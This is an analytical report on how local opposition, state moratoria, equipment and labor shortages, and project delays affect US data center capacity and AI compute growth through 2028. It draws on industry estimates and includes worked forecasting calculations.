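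Many of the canceled projects would have failed anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis classified about three-quarters of the load requests in Texas as phantom demand. If the same share of canceled projects would never have been built, opposition stopped about 2–7 GW of serious capacity in nine months. The true figure could be higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

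A better estimate would require knowing how far each project had progressed, but the published totals don't show how many had land, equipment on order or a grid agreement. Heatmap News notes that proposals are most likely to fail early, which suggests that most of these projects had no equipment on order or grid agreement. Developers who apply for rezoning usually have at least an option to buy the land.

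### Where moratoria apply

Local governments usually adopt a moratorium to gain time to write new rules, and state law often limits how long it can last. California cities can adopt an urgent moratorium for 45 days and extend it to about two years, according to GatherGov, which tracks local government meetings.

Until the spring of 2026, moratoria had little effect on data center construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted at least 12 states with moratorium bills by April. Four Indiana counties, Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White, had frozen new projects, but none of them had data centers. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 MW, though the state had less than 5 MW planned. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the pause after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in Jay. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* adds that Maine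 did end its tax incentives for data centers.

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. It lasts up to a year and applies to data centers above 50 MW that don't yet have permits to start, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion. That would pay for about 0.3–1 GW, so the direct effect on national capacity is small.

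On September 21, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centers until two audits were complete. Seven weeks earlier, he had ordered the audit that paused new grid connections. On-site gas plants need air permits from the same regulator, so new projects temporarily lost both of their main sources of power, the grid and on-site gas. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as a reversal for Abbott, who had said less than a year earlier that he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development".

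Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals in Texas could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The pause began to lift within months. Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the environmental regulator was reviewing permits again by November 18.

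In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, so moratoria have now spread to places where developers want to build. By August, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods.

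### Court challenges

Some local governments may not have the power to impose a moratorium. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed ban after a state senator told the county it lacked the authority and threatened legal action. This account comes from a National Conference of State Legislatures article reposted on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026).

Some lawsuits call data center moratoria unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap report that the newsletter Faster, Please! listed in August. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have won some of their fights with opponents. But a one-year moratorium could expire before a lawsuit against it ends, so a court victory may not help developers much.

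Opponents also use the courts. In July, the developer QTS abandoned a plan for a 2,100-acre data center campus near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. An approved project can still carry legal risk until the time for appeals has passed.

### What the November elections changed

On November 3, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bloomberg found that only one town voted in favor of data centers. Ruddock counts 13 states in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), perhaps because she includes other kinds of measures.

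Ruddock reports that the group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments against large data centers in ten Ohio cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. A charter works like a local constitution, so a council can't simply repeal the restriction when a developer offers more tax revenue. These amendments are likely to last longer than most moratoria, although the ten places are small and contain little of Ohio's available land.

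The state elections could affect more capacity. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for pauses on data centers. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities. The commission can influence how quickly the state's largest utility adds power plants and how much data centers pay for electricity, though it doesn't decide zoning.

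Ruddock, who supports tighter rules, acknowledges in her opinion piece that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. A candidate's call for a pause is also weak evidence of what a governor will do. New governors may need their legislatures to agree, and they may not want to lose the jobs and tax revenue that construction brings. The outcomes in Georgia and Texas matter most, since a pause in Maine would stop almost no construction.

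### Why Washington can't overrule a county

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers, make federal land available and speed up federal permits. The order helps projects that are on federal land or need a federal permit, but a data center on private land may need few federal approvals.

The presidential order does not change local zoning because it directs only federal agencies. States regulate land use and delegate much of that power to cities and counties. Developers can partly avoid county opposition by building on federal land, but the power lines and pipelines that serve the site may still have to cross private or state land.

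Congress could pass a law limiting local control over data centers, as it did for cell towers in 1996, when it barred local governments from effectively prohibiting wireless service. The Trump administration has not asked for such a law. In December 2025, the president ordered his advisers to recommend a law that would override some state AI rules. According to Mondaq, the order excludes "otherwise lawful" state laws on data center infrastructure from that recommendation.

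In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data centers in March 2026, though Bisnow considers it unlikely to pass. A federal override is politically risky too, because about 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities, according to polls cited by McGuireWoods.

### Whether opposition stops serious projects

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that opposition mostly stops projects that are still only plans. They looked at withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states and found that nearly all had no equipment on order, no grid agreement and no chance of opening in 2026. They argued that opposition rarely stops a large, well-funded project but can delay it by adding months to permits and hearings. Their main example was Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

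Three months later, Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that opposition and shortages of labor and equipment were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies. Several events since June support this. QTS, one of the largest US data center developers, gave up a plan it had pursued for years. Loudoun's pause affects a county where many experienced developers want to build. In Texas, the 17 sites that ERCOT's freeze held up needed only final approval, so the freeze reached beyond speculative projects.

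But these events don't show that opposition is stopping many data centers already under construction. New York exempted sites with permits to start construction, and Loudoun's vote concerned new applications. The 17 Texas sites were waiting for approval they may still get. So SemiAnalysis still seems right about capacity due in 2026, and probably about most of what should open in 2027.

The evidence for later years is less reassuring. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so refusing one now does not affect this year's capacity but reduces the choice of sites for 2029. A speculative project can also become a serious one if a hyperscaler signs a lease.

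### Whether the compute moves elsewhere

Refusing a permit for a data center lowers total compute only if its chips can't be installed elsewhere. If a county refuses a 500 MW campus after a year of hearings, a developer with another approved site may lose little time, while one that has to start over could lose a year or more.

Moving also requires a spare site, because taking a site that another campus would have used only displaces that campus. Existing buildings offer little room. The vacancy rate in the main North American markets was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which summarizes figures from the property company CBRE. Of the 10,903 MW of supply, about 150 MW was vacant, less than a third of what the campus would need.

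But developers seem to have planned many more sites than they can use. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap finds that projects worth roughly $1 trillion face meaningful opposition, and that about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were canceled. If half of the $1 trillion were canceled, the country would lose about a sixth of the planned investment. Total construction would fall only if developers had the chips, money and equipment to build more than the remaining $2.5 trillion.

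That comparison combines two companies' lists, and many of the remaining projects may be speculative too. Still, CBRE found a record 7,481 MW under construction in the main markets in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. Earlier opposition didn't stop this growth, but the figures predate the freezes in New York and Texas, so they don't reflect the effect of those restrictions.

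Refusals have therefore probably moved much more compute than they have prevented. The remaining sites may be more expensive, farther from existing power lines, or abroad. If a project moves abroad, a forecast of US compute should subtract all of it, while a forecast of the world total should subtract only the delay.

### Why political limits are hard to forecast

Forecasters can use factory plans and order books to estimate how many transformers will be available in 2028, but they have nothing similar for local politics. In Texas, Governor Abbott went from promoting AI data centers to freezing their grid connections in about nine months, and regulators resumed work on permits about two months after he halted it.

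Political decisions also affect many sites at once. If 100 counties each independently had a 10% chance of refusing a project, about 10 projects would fail, and developers could plan for that. But a state freeze can stop every project in the state. ERCOT had 8.8 GW of large loads that might connect in the first half of 2027. If there were a 20% chance of a freeze that delayed all of them by a year, the average loss for that half-year would be about 1.8 GW, but the actual loss would be either zero or 8.8 GW.

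Building more data centers can increase local opposition because more residents come into contact with them. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The refusal rate measured in 2025 could therefore be too low an estimate for 2028, or too high if developers offer communities better terms or electricity bills stop rising.

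Faster, Please!, which favors faster technological growth, expects opposition to delay data centers and raise their costs, but not to stop the buildout. It compares data centers with nuclear power, which declined because of poor economics as well as public hostility. Data centers have much stronger financial support for now. If investors lost confidence while opposition was growing, developers would have less reason to spend years fighting for a site.

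Separate scenarios are probably the best way to include politics in a compute forecast. In the main scenario, local refusals continue and developers find other sites, with little effect on total compute. In another scenario, Texas, Georgia and Virginia restrict new projects at the same time for a year or more. That would have little effect on sites already under construction but could leave too few approved sites for 2029 and 2030.

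## How much planned capacity arrives late and what that does to compute growth

Late transformers, missing pipelines and local refusals all limit compute by delaying data centers past the opening dates their developers announced, or by preventing them from opening at all. In 2026, several firms estimated how much capacity would be late. Their estimates ranged from very little to half, mostly because they counted different projects.

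### What each estimate counts

Goldman Sachs compared developers' schedules with what later opened and found that about 72% of US data centers due within the next four quarters had opened on time in the past. For the current boom, the bank assumes that about 60% of capacity due in the next year will open on time, and 50% of capacity due over the next two years, since sites with distant opening dates are more likely to miss them.

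The most widely repeated figure comes from Sightline Climate, an energy data company. In February, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted at least 16 GW due to open during the year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction, and expected 30–50% of the total to be late. The count covers sites above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. Sightline Climate (2026) describes the 30–50% estimate as a share of global capacity, but many people have since applied it to the United States. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the same figures but attributed them to a firm called Currence, so it is not a second measurement.

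SynMax, which uses satellite images to judge whether construction is far enough along, estimates that about 40% of US data center sites due in 2026 could miss their dates by more than three months (published by the Financial Times and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). SynMax had also found that typical construction was getting faster. Both findings can be right if developers are promising even shorter schedules.

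Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give figures of about 1% and under 5% for how much their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed in six months, not for how late sites open. If they correctly predict that a developer will miss its deadline by a year, the site opens late but their forecast doesn't change.

| Source | Projects counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | US sites with a scheduled opening date | 72% on time in the past, 60% expected over the next year |
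| Sightline Climate | Sites above 50 MW worldwide, announced since 2024 | 30–50% of 2026 capacity expected to be late |
| SynMax, in Tom's Hardware | US sites due in 2026, seen by satellite | 40% at risk of running over three months late |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North American sites they consider likely to open | Forecast moved by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and under 5% for sites built for tenants |

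The share of capacity reported as late depends on which projects are counted. Suppose developers schedule 20 GW at sites with land, power and permits, and 18 GW of it opens on time. They also announce 16 GW at sites with none of these, and none of that opens. A firm that counts all 36 GW will report that half is late, while a firm that counts only the first group will report 10%, even though both expect the same 18 GW to open.

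Real projects can be just as hard to classify. CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with the first 50 MW due in the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted all 1.2 GW as opening that year, which would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24. Another developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

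SemiAnalysis considers a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. The test is sensible, but it makes the firm's record look better than the industry's because it excludes many of the sites most likely to fail. Latitude Media notes that some of those failures are deliberate, because developers test several sites in parallel.

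The estimates agree more closely about the past. Wang found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and that another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. That leaves less than 74% of capacity on time, or about 64% if the postponed projects were of average size. Goldman's historical figure is 72%. SynMax's figure of 40% of sites delayed also fits with Goldman's expectation that 60% of capacity will be on time over the next year, although SynMax counts sites rather than capacity and ignores delays of less than three months.

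However, Sightline's count of 5 GW under construction looks too low to be a good guide to how much could open in 2026. Axios reports that Sightline's data show nearly 6 GW coming online worldwide in 2025, while Goldman counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Knuhtsen and colleagues also found that the two largest hyperscalers had more than 5 GW under construction between them, without counting sites that other developers were building.

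### How much has opened

US data center capacity grew nearly 30% between the start of 2026 and late November, according to a Goldman Sachs note reported in Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). That is an increase of about 13 GW from about 45 GW at the end of 2025. Developers added only 2.2 GW in the first quarter, so about 11 GW opened in the next eight months.

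In October, Goldman raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 GW to 64 GW and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW to 90 GW, as China National Radio (2026) reported. The yearly additions in the table follow from those totals.

| Period | US capacity added | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 GW | Opened |
| 2025 | 8.5 GW | Opened |
| 2026, to late November | about 13 GW | Opened |
| 2026, full year | about 19 GW | Forecast in October |
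| 2027 | about 26 GW | Forecast in October |
| 2028 | 52 GW | Possible, according to Goldman in November |

With five weeks left in the year, developers had almost reached Goldman's May forecast of 13.6 GW for the full year. The October forecast looks harder to meet, because about 6 GW more would have to open in those five weeks. The bank may also have raised its estimate of capacity at the end of 2025, in which case the gap is smaller.

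The forecast for 2027 has changed more. Goldman expected 36 GW of additions in May but only about 26 GW in October, partly because some capacity seems to have moved into 2026. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the supply of transformers and cooling equipment. The 52 GW for 2028 is hard to reconcile with that supply because it exceeds the 28–44 GW a year that Wood Mackenzie's forecast for electrical equipment implies for 2030.

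A slowdown in new announcements would affect 2028 and later more than 2027. Wood Mackenzie found that US developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (Munis, 2026). That is still almost three times the capacity they opened in all of 2025, so a shortage of announced projects is unlikely to limit construction soon.

### Whether Goldman's forecast already includes delays

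According to a Korean summary of Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026), the bank's additions for 2026 and 2027 and its total of 95 GW already assume that only 60% of scheduled capacity arrives within one year and 50% within two. Multiplying the 13.6 GW for 2026 by 60% to get about 8 GW would therefore count the delays twice.

In May, Goldman Sachs forecast that 13.6 GW would open during the year, including 2.2 GW that had opened in the first quarter and 11.5 GW in the remaining three (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The 11.5 GW was 60% of what developers had scheduled for those three quarters, so they had scheduled about 19 GW. By late November, they had opened about 11 GW, or 57% of that amount, though some of it may have come from sites that weren't on the May schedule.

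The choice of data can affect a forecast as much as the discount does. Goldman's commodities team, which uses schedules from Aterio, forecast in May that US data centers would draw 66 GW in 2027. The bank's equity researchers used data from 451 Research and forecast 50 GW. The October revision implies about 60 GW.

### Where Stargate stands

Stargate is a $500 billion data center project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined the project's seven US sites in April using satellite images and public documents.

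| Site | Running in April 2026 | Planned | Construction began | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 0 | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
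| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

Less than 7% of the planned capacity was running, but construction or land clearing had begun at all seven sites. Epoch AI concluded that there was enough time to finish by 2029.

The first two buildings at the Abilene campus opened 12 months after crews began putting up the structure, the fastest time that the data company Cleanview had measured. The next two were due in March 2026 but were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Power and cooling faults took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter, so even an energized building may not provide all the compute a forecast assumes.

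Trackers sometimes disagree about whether a building is running. Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were operating in April, while Cleanview's account implies two. Cleanview also gives March 2026 as the date when Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passes 1 GW, while Epoch AI's database gives October. That seven-month gap is longer than many of the delays these firms are trying to measure.

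Satellite images can show a finished roof and its chillers but not the servers inside. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from its cooling equipment, and cautions that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice its model's estimate. Its estimates were much more accurate than that at the few sites where it could check them.

The size of a delay also depends on what the developer promised. Tom's Hardware describes the Shackelford campus as a 1.4 GW project due in the second half of 2026, but Epoch AI reports that this date is for handing over the first building and expects the full campus in late 2028. SynMax doubted that even one building would be ready by the 2026 date. OpenAI and Oracle deny that the site is late.

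A cancellation by one company may not change the total either. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Delays at the other campuses would affect OpenAI more than the national total. If all five campuses due in late 2028 slipped past the end of that year, OpenAI would be without 8.1 GW, most of its Stargate capacity. That is only about 6% of the 142 GW the United States would have by then if Goldman's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 came true.

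Existing plans suggest that the record capacity for a single site will grow more slowly. In Epoch AI's database, it rises from 946 MW in June 2026 to 1,925 MW in March 2028, doubling in 21 months. Since mid-2024 it has doubled about every ten months. Developers could still announce or speed up a larger site before 2028, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Causes of delay and the shortage of skilled trades

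Goldman Sachs wrote in May that shortages of supplies and labor were the most common causes of delay. Yet *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites an October count by the bank that directly links 76 of 86 canceled or significantly delayed projects to local opposition. The two findings probably describe different kinds of delay, since a rejected rezoning can publicly end a project, while a late switchgear delivery may set a site back by a few months without attracting attention.

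The labor shortage is mainly in skilled trades. Construction executives say data center sites lack electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware. Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure* (2026) reported in February that Goldman Sachs saw the industry's bottleneck moving from power generation equipment to labor. Goldman's *GS SUSTAIN* (2026), published a week later, lists the availability of people among six factors that will shape data center power growth.

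Labor limits how fast developers can build because they can't stockpile an electrician's work the way they can buy a transformer two years ahead and store it. Higher pay attracts workers from other sites and industries, but only slowly increases the number who are qualified. Cleanview reports that thousands of people worked around the clock on the first buildings at Abilene. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that hyperscalers there pay inflated wages and provide housing on site.

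Suppose a region has 6,000 electricians available for data centers and each campus needs 2,000 of them for two years. The region can build three campuses at a time. A fourth would have to wait, or all four would finish late. If prefabrication moved a quarter of the electrical work into factories, each campus would need 1,500 electricians, and the same workforce could build all four.

The evidence for a labor shortage comes mostly from builders, who have a reason to blame others for their delays, and the number of months it adds to a typical project is hard to estimate. Developers still found enough workers to open about 50% more capacity by late November 2026 than in all of 2025, so the shortage has not stopped growth so far. The shortage could become more serious if developers try to open 52 GW in 2028.

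### What a delay does to compute

The amount of compute is power capacity multiplied by compute per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If a forecast extends that rate and every new site then opens six months late, the world will have, at any date, only the compute the forecast gave for six months earlier:

2.6^(−0.5) ≈ 0.62

Compute is therefore 38% below the forecast, which is the same as being six months late. Growth stops for the first six months, while no new sites open, and then returns to 2.6-fold a year.

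The loss is smaller if compute was growing more slowly to begin with:

| Delay to every new site | Growth of 1.7-fold a year | Growth of 2.2-fold a year | Growth of 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% below forecast | 18% | 21% |
| 6 months | 23% | 33% | 38% |
| 12 months | 41% | 55% | 62% |

These losses are close to a worst case, because a site that opens late can use newer chips if its owner hasn't already bought the old ones. If compute per watt improves 1.35-fold a year, power capacity only has to grow 1.93-fold a year for compute to grow 2.6-fold. A six-month delay to power alone would then leave compute 28% below the forecast instead of 38%.

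Most sites aren't late. If 40% of new capacity opened three months late and the rest on time, compute would be about 8.5% below the forecast, or roughly five weeks behind.

A forecast that extrapolates from past growth should need an even smaller reduction. More than a quarter of capacity was already late, so the growth trend includes those delays and only the increase in lateness needs subtracting. If the on-time share falls from 72% to 60%, another 12% of new capacity is late. With a six-month delay, the extra loss is 12% × 38%, or about 5%, which is less than three weeks of growth.

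### What a lasting cap does

A cap on how much capacity can open each year slows compute growth more than a one-off delay does. Suppose a country has 45 GW of data centers and plans to add 50 GW over two years. It will have 95 GW if it delivers everything, but only 75 GW if it delivers 60%, or 30 GW. These totals are close to Goldman's May forecast, but that forecast already included a discount, so the 75 GW is only an illustration.

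If the sites that make up the missing 20 GW open a few months later, the result is only a delay, but if the country can never open more than 15 GW a year, the gap between planned and actual capacity keeps widening. The table compares both cases with planned growth continuing at about 45% a year.

| Years from now | Planned | Every new site six months late | No more than 15 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
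| 0 | 45 GW | 45 GW | 45 GW |
| 1 | 65 GW | 54 GW | 60 GW |
| 2 | 95 GW | 79 GW | 75 GW |
| 3 | 138 GW | 115 GW | 90 GW |
| 4 | 201 GW | 166 GW | 105 GW |

After two years, the delayed country and the capped one look almost the same. By the fourth year, the delayed country is still 17% below its plan but growing 45% a year, while the capped one is 48% below and growing 17% a year. A forecaster therefore can't tell from two years of disappointing openings which problem a country has. Yearly additions are more useful because they keep rising after a delay but level off under a cap. US additions have risen every year since 2024.

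The percentage loss for AI can be larger than the loss in these totals, which include ordinary data centers. If ordinary data centers used 40 GW in both of the two-year cases, AI would have 35 GW instead of 55 GW, a loss of 36% compared with 21% for the total.

Delays could also cause a lasting slowdown by reducing financing. Late sites earn nothing while their owners pay interest, and Mills reports that Goldman expects debt to fund about 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027. If lenders lent less after missed deadlines, developers would start fewer sites for later years. But slower construction could protect investors by giving demand time to catch up with spending.

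### How to add these limits to a forecast

A forecaster can start with a list of projects and sort them by progress, giving sites under construction a high chance of opening near their planned date and sites without land, power or permits a low one. Forecasts such as Goldman's already include this discount, so a forecaster who starts from one should go straight to the limits it leaves out.

The next step is to replace the single opening date with a range of delays. Suppose 60% of new capacity opens on time, 25% opens six months late and 15% opens a year late. With planned growth of 2.6-fold a year, compute after the first year would be this share of the forecast:

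0.60 + 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 0.81

Compute would be 19% below the forecast, or about two and a half months behind. The shares are invented because published estimates contain much more information about how many sites are late than about how late they are. Data on the length of delays would improve this calculation more than another estimate of the share of sites that are late.

After accounting for delays, the forecaster estimates how much capacity the scarcest input can support each year and moves anything above that into the next year. If developers had 52 GW ready for 2028 but electrical equipment for only 40 GW, 12 GW would move to 2029. If they then planned another 60 GW for 2029 and equipment supply grew 30% to 52 GW, 20 GW would have to wait until 2030. The backlog would grow even though suppliers were expanding quickly. The forecaster also has to compare each year's result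 with the supply of chips.

Delays at different sites are correlated, partly because of state freezes and partly because neighboring sites, such as Abilene and Shackelford County, compete for the same electricians. Suppose a forecast includes 20 sites of 1 GW, each with a 30% chance of slipping by a year. On average, 6 GW would arrive late. If the delays were unrelated, the late capacity would usually be between 4 and 8 GW. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of sites, the usual range would be about 1 to 11 GW.

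Correlated delays across sites can reduce expected compute even when average site capacity stays the same. Suppose there are enough chips for 15 GW. If there are always sites for 15 GW, then 15 GW opens. If there is instead an equal chance of having sites for 10 GW or 20 GW, average site capacity is still 15 GW, but only 10 GW opens in the bad case and chips limit the good case to 15 GW, so the average that opens is 12.5 GW. A model that uses average delays leaves out this loss. Spare sites in several states would reduce it.

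### What slower compute growth would mean for AI progress

AI can keep improving even if compute grows more slowly, because developers also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If compute growth fell to 1.7-fold and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, agent capacity would still triple each year. But efficiency might then improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

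The leading AI companies could also take a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they started at 25% and tripled their compute every year, they would be using all of it after almost ten years if total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, or after about two and a half years if it grew 1.7-fold. A cap on new sites would therefore probably affect other users of AI chips first, and the largest training runs only later.
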